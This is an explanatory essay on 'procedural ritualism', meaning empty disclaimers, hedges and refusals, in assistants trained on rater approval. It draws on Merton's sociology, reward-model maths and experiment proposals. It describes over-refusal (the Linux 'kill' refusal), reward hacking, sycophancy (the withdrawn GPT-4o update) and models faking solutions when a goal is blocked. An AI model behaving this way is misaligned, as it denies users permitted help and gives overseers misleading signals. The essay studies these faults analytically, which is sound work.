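# Procedural ritualism in AI assistants trained on rater approval

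## The question, and how assistants are trained on approval

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that learn to continue text, which their developers then train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. In part of that further training, people, or other models standing in for them, judge the assistant's answers, and the assistant becomes more likely to give the kind of answers they approve. One way this could go wrong is procedural ritualism, in which the assistant produces the outward form of good conduct (a disclaimer, a hedge, a referral to a professional, a refusal, a visible check of its own work) where the form does not serve its purpose, and the task suffers. The word "ritualism" comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote about people who keep to the rules after losing sight of what the rules are for. The evidence is mixed on whether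 training on approval teaches assistants to behave like this.

Suppose someone writes that they get dizzy and can't see when they stand up too quickly, and asks what is wrong with them. The assistant might give a familiar kind of answer. It says that it is not a doctor and that dizziness can have many causes, and lists eleven, from dehydration to brain tumors. It then tells the user to consult a healthcare professional and adds that the information is for educational purposes only. Nothing in this answer is false, but the user still doesn't know whether to drink a glass of water or go to a hospital.

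OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains the same question with an approved reply of two short paragraphs. The reply gives the likely cause, a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing (orthostatic hypotension), and mentions dehydration and certain medications as common reasons. It suggests standing up slowly and advises seeing a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe.

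The good answer hedges and refers too. Its referral, though, tells the user which symptoms should send them to a doctor, and that is information they can act on. OpenAI rejects the bare diagnosis "You have orthostatic hypotension" and asks for a concise disclaimer on medical, legal and financial matters. It also rejects replies that offer little else. Asked whether to buy stock in a company called Acme, an assistant that only disclaims and remarks that investing depends on one's goals has broken the rules. The approved reply to that question disclaims as well, and recommends a licensed professional, but it adds that broad index funds suit most people better than single stocks and offers to set out the case for and against Acme. Counting disclaimers would not tell the two replies apart. (These examples date from October 2025; OpenAI revised the document again in August 2026, according to OpenAI's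 *Model Release Notes*.)

### What the definition takes in and leaves out

An answer shows procedural ritualism when it contains a form of good conduct, the form does not serve its purpose in that case, and the task suffers. A lazy or mistaken answer that makes no show of care is bad but not ritualistic. A warning that stops someone from combining two dangerous medicines is not ritualistic either, even if it doubles the length of the reply, because it serves its purpose. A one-line disclaimer under a full and useful answer may help nobody, but it does not qualify because it barely hinders the user.

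The definition includes the words "in that case" because the same sentence can be useful in one answer and empty in the next. OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. On that ranking, a hedge makes a right answer slightly worse and a wrong answer slightly better. Whether the hedge is useful therefore depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong, which no one can tell from the hedge alone. The definition concerns what an answer contains and what follows from it, so it applies whether or not a language model has anything like an official's anxieties.

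Procedural ritualism resembles three better-known faults. One is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, for instance by changing a factual answer to match an opinion the user has revealed. A ritualistic answer, by contrast, may not flatter anyone. But an answer can have both faults. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an opinion on a "haiku" about a fast-food meal in a hotel room. The reply that OpenAI faults is written as a critique but contains no criticism. It praises the vivid image and the choice of details, and never mentions that the poem ignores the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern.

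Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, and much of it fits the definition of ritualism. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 textbook on training from approval, Lambert reproduces an exchange in which a user asks an early assistant how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a running program. The assistant replied that it could not help to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". It recommended reading the documentation, listed some tools for gathering information, and warned against acting without proper authorization. The list included `kill`, the command the user needed, but the assistant didn't indicate that this was the answer. A refusal that averts some risk but withholds too much help is over-refusal without ritualism, because it still serves part of its purpose. Lambert also cautions against blaming the training method alone for such replies.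 The developers' guidelines for the data determined the balance between caution and help, operating instructions and separate safety filters also played a part, and these refusals have become less prominent over time.

Reward hacking means raising the score used in training while moving away from the goal behind it. It includes much behavior that nobody would mistake for good conduct, such as repeating rare words because a quirk in the scoring favors them. It also leaves out some ritualism. If a developer's instructions call for a disclaimer on every medical answer and the model learns to supply one, the model has done exactly what the developer asked, and the fault lies with the developer.

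### From examples and comparisons to a score

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a large body of text, so it can continue a question with more questions as readily as with an answer. To make it an assistant, developers usually start with supervised training, in which they collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to produce similar answers. People once wrote most of these examples, but stronger models now generate a large share of them. At this stage, before anyone has rewarded its answers, the model can already pick up a form by imitation. If most of the medical examples open with a disclaimer, most of the model's medical answers will too.

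The next stage of training uses comparisons. Judging which of two answers is better is much easier than writing a good one, and Lambert gives this as a central reason the approach works so well. A rater, often a contractor with long written instructions, sees a request and two answers and marks a preference, sometimes on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" and sometimes on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Developers commonly reduce this mark to which answer won, and an answer can win even when both are wrong.

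That reduction discards a lot of information, including the rater's reasons. One rater may have picked an answer for its advice, despite three paragraphs of warnings, and another may have picked it because of the warnings. Both choices produce the same entry in the data. *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook complains that preferences with many dimensions end up "squashed into one number".

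That number comes from the reward model, a second model which developers train on the raters' choices to predict which answer a rater would prefer. It assigns every answer a score r. The usual way to connect scores with choices goes back to a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose two answers give the same advice, but only A includes a disclaimer. If the reward model scores A at 1.4 and B at 1.0, the gap is 0.4, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.60 that a rater prefers A. Equal scores would give 0.50. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores until the probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters prefer the version with the disclaimer six times in ten, a well-fitted reward model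 will add about 0.4 to an answer's score for the disclaimer, whether or not the disclaimer helped anyone.

In practice, reward models predict the rater's choice in no more than 60 to 75 percent of comparisons held back from training, according to Lambert and Calandra's *The Alignment Ceiling*. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Some of the errors presumably arise because raters disagree with one another.

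### Training against the score

In the next stage, the assistant, which developers now call the policy, writes answers to many requests. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This stage is reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Left to itself, the algorithm would push the policy toward whatever text happens to score highest, however strange. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy then maximizes, on average,

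reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for different texts have moved, and β sets how much the movement costs.

In the disclaimer example, suppose the starting model writes versions A and B equally often. At the exact optimum of the formula above, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). With a heavy penalty, β = 1, the factor is about 1.5 and the disclaimer appears in 60 percent of answers, the same rate at which raters favored it. With a lighter penalty, β = 0.1, the factor is about 55 and the disclaimer appears in 98 percent. Raters who only slightly prefer a form can therefore end up with an assistant that almost never omits it. These figures are not forecasts, because real training stops short of the optimum and a disclaimer competes with everything else in an answer.

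This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. Lambert distinguishes the resulting problem, over-optimization, from the more familiar overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimized policy earns more reward on new requests as well as old, but the reward only approximates what the developers want. The textbook's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that help no more than short ones.

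Lambert and Calandra argue that reward models overvalue phrases that do nothing for the user, including safety flags, and that the training algorithm exploits this error. They link it to ChatGPT habits that John Schulman of OpenAI listed in a 2023 talk, including hedging, self-doubt and refusals. Their position paper proposes an explanation for these habits but does not measure how much of the hedging was useless, or how much of it came from the reward model and how much from example answers or written policy.

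Developers can easily miss the problem because they commonly treat a rising reward as a sign that the model is improving. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces that assumption to control engineering, where a reward could stand for something definite, such as the energy a machine consumes. Human preferences don't give the reward such a definite meaning. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that endorsed nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert's *Lecture 9*, the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics. The fault in that case was sycophancy, but an increase in useless caution could pass the same metrics just as easily.

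### AI judges, rubrics and answers that can be checked

Human raters are no longer the only source of approval. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 7* that a human comparison costs between one and ten dollars or more, while a comparison by a language model costs less than a cent. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, was the first recorded large-scale use of AI judges. The model first criticized and rewrote its own answers using a written list of principles, and Anthropic trained it on the rewrites. A model then used those principles to choose between pairs of answers, and Anthropic trained the reward model on its choices. In January 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude still ranks possible responses for use in training later versions. Anthropic also still uses human feedback. For sensitive conversations, it says the "appropriate" answer is defined by both people's preferences and the company's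 own idea of Claude's character.

Lambert passes on a rule of thumb that human judgments are noisy but not very biased, while AI judgments are consistent but systematically biased. If that is right, AI judges could make ritualism worse in one respect. Human raters' differing preferences about disclaimers partly cancel out, whereas an AI judge biased toward disclaimers would favor them consistently.

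Since late 2024, developers have also widely used rubrics, lists of criteria against which a judge checks an answer. A sample rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit requires exactly five, each from a different culture and period, and adds softer criteria such as engaging language. Each criterion contributes to the reward. The judge may find the number of artifacts much easier to verify than whether the language is engaging, and a list could meet both criteria without being useful to a curator.

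In mathematics, by contrast, when a problem has a known answer, a program can compare the model's result with it and give a reward only for a match, so adding caveats to a wrong answer doesn't help. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) draws the same distinction: mathematics has objective criteria of success, while what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on context and value judgments. Checkable rewards remove the direct reward for looking careful, though empty habits can survive if they never change the final answer.

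The dizzy user's question has no such check. The outcome that matters, whether this person avoids falling and sees a doctor if they need one, comes later, and the rater doesn't see it. The rater sees only two pieces of text, in which care is easier to recognize than usefulness. The reward records which text the rater preferred, but not why. The policy learns whatever raised the score, and OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then misbehave in situations that training did not cover. The user gets an answer that might have pleased a rater but may not include useful advice, such as to stand up slowly.

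## Merton's ritualism and the study of organizations

Like raters, managers of large organizations can often check whether an employee followed a procedure more easily than whether the procedure helped anyone. Merton wrote about the results in 1938 and 1940. He used the word "ritualism" in both papers but attributed it to different causes, and the difference affects where one should expect to find it in a language model.

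### A goal out of reach

In *Social Structure and Anomie*, Merton (1938) wanted to explain crime and other deviance without blaming biological drives. He argued that every society sets goals and acceptable ways of pursuing them, and that it can stress one far more than the other. He thought Americans of all classes learned to want wealth, while many had little legitimate chance of getting it. A person in that position can keep or drop the goal, and keep or drop the accepted means, which gives four possible responses. Merton added a fifth for people who want to replace both.

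| Adaptation | Goal | Accepted means |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | keeps | keeps |
| Innovation | keeps | drops |
| Ritualism | drops | keeps |
| Retreatism | drops | drops |
| Rebellion | replaces | replaces |

Merton's "innovation" covers fraud and theft. His examples include Al Capone and football players who secretly slug the other team's star. Retreatists, among whom Merton counted vagrants and drug addicts, give up both the goal and the rules.

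Merton gives ritualists very little space in the paper. They conclude that the goal is beyond their reach and drop it, but go on obeying the rules, like a clerk who has stopped hoping for promotion but still arrives on time and fills in every form. Merton attributes their obedience to upbringing. When the way to a goal is blocked, people who have absorbed the goal but not the rules will cheat, while people who have absorbed the rules to an extreme degree will keep following them. So even in 1938, his explanation of ritualism involved both a blocked goal and rules that someone had learned too well.

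Merton meant the five labels to describe what people do in a particular role, so the same person can be a conformist in one activity and a ritualist in another. He also noted that ritualists may have a story about how the procedure still serves its purpose, but would follow it anyway. Their explanations are therefore poor evidence that the procedure works.

### Rules that become ends

The other account comes from "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", an essay of 1940 that reappears in Merton's *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). Here nobody's goal is out of reach. The officials could often help the people in front of them, and the rules get in the way. Merton's argument has four steps:

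1. An effective bureaucracy needs officials who respond reliably and keep strictly to the regulations.
2. Their devotion turns the rules into absolutes, which they no longer connect with a set of purposes.
3. They then adapt badly to special conditions that the authors of the rules did not foresee.
4. The qualities that make the bureaucracy efficient in general therefore make it inefficient in particular cases.

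Merton's argument depends mostly on how the first step leads to the second. He compares the organization to an engineer who makes the supports of a bridge stronger than the expected load requires. An organization that depends on discipline builds in a similar margin of safety by making its officials more attached to their duties than the work requires. That attachment then shifts from the organization's aims to the details of its rules. Merton calls this the displacement of goals, in which following the rules, originally a means, becomes an end in itself.

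The essay offers some reasons why the surplus devotion would settle on the details and not on the aims, but does not demonstrate that this must happen. Seniority, pensions and regular raises reward officials for conforming and make them timid. Colleagues who expect to spend their careers together defend their shared interests, sometimes in ways that harm the public. They also take pride in their routines and resent outsiders who try to change those routines. General rules encourage officials to sort people into categories, so they overlook what is unusual about a case, which is often what the client came to explain.

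Merton's example of the result is Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, and the law required five years of continuous residence. The Department of Labor ruled that the Antarctic expedition had interrupted his residence, although he had traveled on a ship that flew the American flag and had stayed at Little America, in a region to which the United States had a claim because Americans had explored and occupied it. The naturalization bureau replied that it could not assume Little America was American soil, because that would mean taking a position on an international question.

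Merton took the story from a 1931 newspaper report, so it illustrates the idea but doesn't show how common such cases were. The bureau's reason was defensible, since few people would want naturalization clerks to settle territorial claims in Antarctica. But the residence rule presumably exists to ensure that newcomers have real ties to the country, and a voyage with an American expedition seems unlikely to have weakened Balchen's.

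The essay also borrows the economist Thorstein Veblen's idea of "trained incapacity", which doesn't require devotion. Merton illustrates it with an example from the critic Kenneth Burke. Someone trains chickens to come for food at the sound of a bell, and later rings the same bell to call them to slaughter. The chickens come as they were trained to and are killed, because they don't recognize that the situation has changed.

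### When superiors count the work

Several later studies traced empty procedure to what superiors chose to count, a simpler cause than either of Merton's. In *The dynamics of bureaucracy*, first published in 1955, Blau (1963) studied two government agencies. One was a public employment agency that judged its interviewers by how many interviews they held. According to Martin's summary of a 1956 review of such cases by V. F. Ridgway, the interviewers hurried through their interviews and found jobs for very few applicants. In another of Ridgway's cases, a law enforcement agency set its investigators a quota of eight cases a month. Toward the end of the month, the investigators picked quick, easy cases while more urgent ones waited.

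Ridgway found that counting more things, an obvious remedy, also causes problems. With several measures, employees have to guess whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. Managers can avoid that by combining the measures into a single weighted score, much as developers do with a rubric, but when the Air Force tried this with its crews, morale fell and crews became hostile to one another.

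Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" made the general point in its title. One of Kerr's examples is medical diagnosis. A doctor can declare a healthy person sick, which causes needless worry and treatment, or declare a sick person healthy, which may be fatal. Patients hope for doctors who avoid both mistakes. But a doctor who misses a disease may face a lawsuit and disgrace, while one who diagnoses a disease that isn't there can call it prudence, so doctors have a reason to err toward declaring people sick. They can do this without revering any rule, because they are responding to how other people reward and punish them.

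When an organization counts the wrong thing, it is often because it can't count the right one. Warner and Havens (1968), in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, linked the problem to intangible goals. Bohte and Meier (2000), in *Goal displacement*, describe how this works in public agencies. How much workplace discrimination an agency has prevented is hard to measure, but its inspections and closed cases are easy to count, so people judge the agency by those. Raters face the same problem with the dizzy user in the first section.

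Counting can also lead people to cheat. Ethical Systems' *Middle Meddling* describes a study by Niki den Nieuwenboer, João da Cunha and Linda Treviño of a telecommunications company with 10,000 employees. The team observed managers and sales staff for 15 months, with one of the researchers working inside the company. Upper management set targets for sales and sales-related work. Middle managers pushed their subordinates into making the unit's performance look good, and most subordinates went along, even those with ethical doubts. In Insurance Journal's *How Middle Managers Coerce Employees into Deceiving Upper Management* (2017), den Nieuwenboer calls this "a kind of goal displacement" and adds that upper management never checked whether people were doing the work behind the numbers. In Merton's 1938 table, however, these managers were innovators, because they pursued the appearance of success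 by forbidden means. A badly chosen measure can evidently lead to either ritualism or innovation, which makes it harder to predict how a model will behave under one.

### Rules that serve someone else

So far the empty procedure has looked useless to everyone. Alvin Gouldner's study of a gypsum plant shows that the answer can depend on whom one asks. In the late 1940s Gouldner's team studied the plant and its mine, as Talking About Organizations' *Patterns of Bureaucracy* recounts. A strict new manager, under pressure to raise production, had replaced a lenient one and tightened rules that workers had been free to bend. Gouldner, in *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy*, found three patterns:

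- **Mock bureaucracy.** Nobody enforces the rule and nobody obeys it.
- **Representative bureaucracy.** Managers enforce the rule and workers obey it, because both see the point.
- **Punishment-centered bureaucracy.** One side tries to impose the rule and the other resists.

*Two Types of Bureaucracy* (Adler and Borys, 1996) gives examples of three kinds of rule: no-smoking rules in the 1950s, safety rules, and rules against taking company property for personal use. The safety rules matter most here because workers followed them closely and were right to, which shows that close obedience is not by itself a sign of ritualism.

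In their 1977 article "Institutionalized Organizations: Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony", John Meyer and Brian Rowan went further, arguing that organizations adopt many offices and procedures because outsiders regard them as proper. These make an organization look legitimate and help it attract support, whether or not they help with the work. To keep them from interfering with daily work, the organization lets its actual practice differ from its formal structure. On this view, a procedure that does nothing for the client may still help the organization survive. An AI assistant's disclaimer could likewise help the company behind it in a lawsuit, even if it is useless to the reader.

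Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell revised this picture in 2012, in "From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk". When an organization adopts a policy and then ignores it, the gap is between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell argued that a gap between means and ends was becoming more common, in which the organization carries out the policy, often at real expense, but the policy has little to do with the goal. An assistant that habitually adds empty disclaimers resembles this second case more than Meyer and Rowan's ceremony, because it actually follows the rule about disclaimers every time, and the user is no better off.

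### Objections to Merton

Sociologists have tested the 1938 theory mostly on crime, with poor results. In *Anomie and Strain*, Featherstone and Deflem (2003) describe studies from the 1970s onward that failed to support it, including three by Allen Liska that contradicted the claim that delinquency comes from a strain between ends and means. Other researchers consider the evidence mixed and blame oversimplified tests. Featherstone and Deflem argue that Merton mixed together two theories, one about a culture that overvalues success and one about people whose way to success is blocked, and that the failed tests count only against the second.

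That theory is the one that matters for ritualism, but the tests studied lawbreakers, and ritualists keep the rules. The theory's failures in those tests make it less likely that blocked goals generally have the effects Merton expected, but they provide little evidence about whether some people respond to a blocked goal by clinging to procedure.

The meanings of Merton's terms also shifted. Featherstone and Deflem cite Donald Levine's count of at least ten definitions of "anomie" in Merton's work between 1938 and 1964. Even so, sociologists increasingly cite the short original paper, while the share of citations that go to its fuller later versions fell from over 80 percent in the 1960s to about 5 percent at the end of the century. Featherstone and Deflem call these references "ceremonial", a word they take from the sociologist Stephen Cole, and a discussion of AI that cites Merton could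 easily add another ceremonial reference.

A different difficulty for the essay on bureaucracy is that formal rules often help. Adler and Borys collect studies of how written procedures affect workers. In an electronics firm and a radio station, more rules were associated with more stress and absences. Among forest rangers and physicians, they were associated with greater satisfaction, and among technical professionals with less alienation. The common belief that rules stifle innovation held in some sectors but not in others, including manufacturing. Adler and Borys suggest that the kind of rule matters more than the number, and distinguish procedures that help employees master their tasks from procedures that managers use to force effort out of them.

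Most of this evidence concerns how employees feel, and an official who is content at work can still turn Balchen away, so the evidence doesn't refute Merton. But it does show that a long rulebook doesn't by itself prove that the people who follow it have lost sight of the goal. The same is true of an assistant whose developer has written a long specification.

### From officials to language models

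Applying Merton's table to an assistant requires choosing whose goal to use. If the goal is the user's task and the accepted means are the kinds of conduct that developers approve of, an assistant that does the task and behaves well is a conformist. One that supplies the warnings and visible checking but leaves the task undone is a ritualist. A retreatist would give up on both, for example by stopping halfway through a program without explanation. A rebel would replace the aims and standards it was given with its own, which over-cautious answers do not do.

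Reward hacking is the counterpart of Merton's innovation. He wrote that innovators attain "at least the simulacrum" of success, and those words would suit a program that passes its tests without solving the problem. But this comparison changes the goal, because a reward-hacking model succeeds at getting reward and may do nothing for the user. If reward is the goal throughout, the category of ritualism no longer applies, because a disclaimer that raises the score is an effective means to that goal, and a model that adds one has not given the goal up. "Ritualism" therefore describes the behavior from the user's point of view and leaves open what, if anything, the model is aiming at.

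The analogy fails in other places too. Merton's official looks forward to a promotion and a pension, but a model has no career, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not the model anticipates the score or cares about it. A model also doesn't spend decades among colleagues whose interests it learns to defend. The second of Merton's four steps depends on an attachment to rules, and no one knows whether models have anything like that.

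Strong optimization might also produce more conformity than the purpose requires, as Merton's margin of safety does, but without any sentiment. As the first section's worked example showed, it can turn raters' slight preference for a disclaimer into a habit that the model almost never breaks. Developers may also add a margin deliberately. Like Kerr's doctors, they have a reason to do so if a dangerous answer brings them more trouble than a useless one.

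The word "displacement" is a further problem, because a goal must exist before it can be displaced. An official who enforces a residence rule may once have known its purpose, but a model can pick up disclaimers from example answers without ever learning what they accomplish, in which case no goal has been displaced. Asking the model why it adds disclaimers would not settle whether it ever learned their purpose, because its training text contains many good reasons for them and it can produce one on request. Merton had already warned against taking a ritualist's explanation as evidence.

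The examples of the hurried interviewers and Burke's chickens apply to AI assistants better than that of the devoted official, because they require only a learner that responds to reward and either a judge who can't see the outcome or a situation that has changed since training. Merton also observed that a private firm's customers can take their trade elsewhere, a check he thought public offices lacked. Assistants face this check too, since users who tire of lectures can switch to another assistant.

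### Two rival predictions

Merton never set the two causes against each other, but they lead to different expectations about where a model's empty forms should turn up.

If the cause is an unreachable goal, empty forms should appear mainly on hard tasks. A model that can't prove a theorem or find a bug would resort to listing considerations, recommending an expert or announcing that it has double-checked, but it would simply complete easy tasks. If the cause is over-learned rules, the forms should appear on easy tasks as well, because the model produces them whenever a request resembles those that called for them in training. The early assistant that declined to explain how to kill a Linux process fits the second pattern. The answer was a single command, and the word "kill" apparently triggered the refusal.

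Suppose researchers find empty forms in 2 percent of a model's answers to easy questions and 40 percent of its answers to hard ones. That would favor the unreachable goal as the cause, while 30 percent on both would favor over-learned rules. Rates of 30 percent on the easy questions and 60 percent on the hard ones would suggest that both causes are at work, which neither paper rules out. The 1938 paper comes close to requiring both, since it says that a blocked goal leads to ritualism in people who have absorbed the rules to an extreme. Read that way, the paper implies that empty forms should become more common on hard tasks mainly in models that have had heavy training in caution, and that models with less of this training should cheat instead.

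A fair test would be difficult to run. Researchers would have to measure how hard each task is for the model in question, which they could do by having it attempt the task many times and using its success rate. They would also have to count only the forms that do no good. A hedge on a hard question is often justified, so a simple count of hedges would rise with difficulty even in a perfectly sensible assistant.

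Hard tasks also tend to be the ones that raters can't check. If a rater can't tell whether a legal argument is sound, they may choose the answer with the more careful tone, and training will then reward a careful tone on such questions. Empty forms would then appear mostly on hard tasks, even if the model had never given up on anything. To distinguish giving up from the effects of poor checking, researchers need tasks that are hard to do but easy to check, such as a puzzle that takes a long search to solve but has a solution anyone can verify quickly. If the forms appear there too, poor checking by raters is a less likely explanation.

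Finding no empty forms on hard tasks would not settle the question either, because blocked goals also lead to dishonesty. Knowledge at Wharton reports that researchers expected people who fell short of a specific goal to misrepresent their performance more often than people who were trying to do their best. A model that can't solve a problem might likewise fake a solution, which researchers would miss if they looked only for disclaimers.

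A more direct test would change the difficulty but keep the request the same. Researchers could ask a model a question it usually gets wrong, then ask it again with a document that contains the answer. If the caveats disappear, they depended on the model's inability to answer. If they stay, the model has probably learned to attach them to that sort of question. The reverse experiment would keep the task equally easy and change only the alarming word, for example by asking how to "stop" a process instead of how to "kill" it. A difference in the model's responses would be hard to explain by an unreachable goal.

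### A rival explanation: formatting instructions

Ritualism in AI assistants may have a cause other than training on rater approval. In *When the Means Become the End*, Lalitha and Claude (2026) apply Merton's concept of ritualism to language models and attribute the behavior to the instructions in the user's prompt. The draft, dated April 2, 2026, lists Anthropic's model Claude as its second author. According to its authorship note, Lalitha A R noticed the problem, and Claude searched the literature, proposed the testable hypothesis and wrote the text.

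The problem began when a researcher gave a model a paper and asked for a research log entry recording why the paper mattered. The entry had four headed sections, accurate claims, proper citations and a discussion of limitations, but a reader six months later would not have learned from it what the paper was good for. Lalitha and Claude call this "instrumental-terminal goal inversion". It occurs when the prompt states both a purpose and formal requirements, and the model meets the requirements but fails the purpose because it treats the requirements as the whole job. They exclude failures caused by factual errors or by misunderstanding the task.

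They hypothesize that the more formal requirements a prompt contains, and the more specific these are, the less likely the output is to serve its purpose, provided that the prompt states the purpose equally clearly each time. Each requirement gives the model one more thing to satisfy, and a required heading is easier to satisfy than a purpose that runs through the whole text. The proposed experiment has three conditions:

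| Condition | What the prompt contains |
|---|---|
| Thin | The purpose only |
| Moderate | The purpose, suggested sections and an approximate length |
| Dense | The purpose, required headings, word limits and mandatory elements |

The tasks would include summarizing a paper for someone deciding whether to read it and explaining a finding to people outside the field. Lalitha and Claude propose three ways to measure success, listed from least to most defensible. The first is to give readers only the output and see whether they can do what it was meant to help them do, such as decide whether to read the paper or explain the finding to someone else. In the second, experts list the three to five things an output must contain and check for them. In the third, researchers cut the text from the end, a little at a time, to see whether the useful content is near the beginning while the later sections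 mostly complete the template. Human volunteers would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The hypothesis predicts that dense instructions will make the humans' work more useful and the models' work less useful.

Nobody has reported running the experiment, and the evidence in the draft is thin. Its main support is a 2023 study of web navigation by Sridhar and colleagues. On tasks of more than 11 steps, a model that read each page and chose the next action in a single prompt scored 7.4, while a system that split the two jobs scored 38.2. But the study changed how the work was divided, not how many formatting rules the model had to follow.

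The draft's comparison with people seems inconsistent with its use of Merton. Lalitha and Claude describe the model's failure as structurally identical to goal displacement in bureaucracies, but also as the inverse of how humans respond to the same constraints. Merton's officials were humans, and dense rules led them astray. The draft also says that bureaucrats choose ritualism, whereas Merton thought they seldom fully realize what has happened. The studies that Adler and Borys collected suggest that people respond well to some rules and badly to others, so the human volunteers might not show a single pattern.

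The draft also doesn't rule out approval as a cause. It says that no reward signal is being gamed, but its explanation includes "a training distribution that rewards well-formed artifacts". Raters who like tidy sections could have produced the habit that a dense template later brings out. The proposed experiment could show that templates make answers less useful, but not why. To find out, researchers could run all three conditions on the same model before and after preference training. If the dense template did as much harm before training as after, approval would not be needed to explain the effect. If the harm grew, approval would be at least part of the cause.

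## What raters reward, and what reward models make of it

Preference training can make a model's answers emptier only if raters, or the reward model that imitates them, sometimes favor an answer's form over its function. Raters have reason to do this because care is easier to recognize in a text than usefulness.

### Why form pays

Suppose an assistant has ten units of effort to divide between form and substance. Each unit spent on form earns 1 point of approval, because the rater always sees it. Each unit spent on substance earns 3 points if the rater notices the improvement and none otherwise. If the rater notices with probability q, substance earns an average of 3q points per unit, so it earns more than form only when q is above 1/3. At q = 0.3, ten units of form earn 10 points and ten units of substance earn an average of 9. An assistant that maximizes average approval will therefore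 put all its effort into form, even though the rater values substance three times as highly when it is visible.

In practice the returns diminish, since a second disclaimer impresses a rater less than the first, and most answers will contain both form and substance. But the example suggests that a developer can shift the balance toward substance by helping raters notice it, which raises q, or by rewarding form less. If a unit of form earned half a point, substance would be the better choice whenever q was above one sixth.

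The example greatly simplifies a model by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In the model, an employee divides effort among tasks that the employer can measure precisely, roughly or not at all. Effort is equally tiring whichever task it goes to, so a bonus for one task draws effort away from the others. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can be the employer's best choice even when some of the work can be measured well, and that a bonus for one task becomes less worthwhile the harder the competing tasks are to measure.

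The comparison is loose because a language model doesn't tire. For a model, the equivalent of effort is how much it has to change. A model that already writes lists can write more of them after a small adjustment, but giving better advice about dizziness may require knowledge it doesn't have. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *From Lists to Emojis*, which describes formatting as a much easier route to a higher reward than better content.

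A developer could also roughly reproduce the fixed wage by leaving approval out of training on questions whose answers raters can't judge. The model would then keep whatever forms it had picked up from the example answers it was trained on.

### Raters who like hedging and raters who don't

The effort example assumes that raters reward form but doesn't specify which forms. Raters differ on this, and they seem to differ most about hedging.

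InstructGPT was a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained on comparisons by human labelers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. They point out that the pumpkin would probably just explode. The model's answer was that there was no way to predict the result accurately. The answer listed factors such as the density of the cannonball and the material of the pumpkin, and ended with a range of possible outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin to the ground to obliterating it.

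They suspected that this habit came partly from their own instructions, which told labelers to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit what one doesn't know. The labelers may therefore have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model learned to do the same. If so, a rule that makes sense for uncertain questions had spread to a question with a fairly clear answer, as one would expect from Merton's account of over-learned rules.

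This is only a suspicion. Ouyang and colleagues chose the pumpkin question to illustrate the fault, did not count how often it occurred, and did not train a second model under different instructions. They did find that reward models trained on four groups of labelers predicted a fifth group's choices almost as well as those of the original four (69.6 percent against 72.4). The labelers therefore largely shared preferences, which could have come from common instructions or from common tastes. The humility was also useful. When told to answer "I have no comment" if it wasn't certain, InstructGPT tended to give an uninformative answer rather than a confident falsehood. GPT-3, which hadn't been trained on labelers' preferences, was worse at this.

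Two years later, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a reward model with the opposite bias. The open-source project OpenAssistant had trained it on several collections of preference data. Zhou and colleagues used it to score answers to questions about capital cities, varying the phrase that introduced the answer:

| Type of answer | Example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
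| Plain | It's Nouakchott. | 4.03 |
| Emphatic | I'm 100% certain it's Nouakchott. | 0.82 |
| Hedged | I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott. | −1.86 |

The gap between plain and hedged answers is 5.89. Under the Bradley–Terry formula from the first section, a gap that size means a rater would choose the plain answer more than 99 times in 100.

The raters had shown a much weaker preference against hedging. In the data behind the reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47 percent of the answers that won and 5.02 percent of the answers that lost. In direct comparisons, hedged answers won 9 percent less often than plain ones. Part of the contrast may come from how the reward model was tested. The capital-city answers differed only in a phrase, while ordinary answers differ in many ways and a hedge seldom decides between them. One of the four datasets was also synthetic, so not every choice in it came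 from a person. Still, the reward model seems to have turned the raters' slight dislike of hedges into a heavy penalty.

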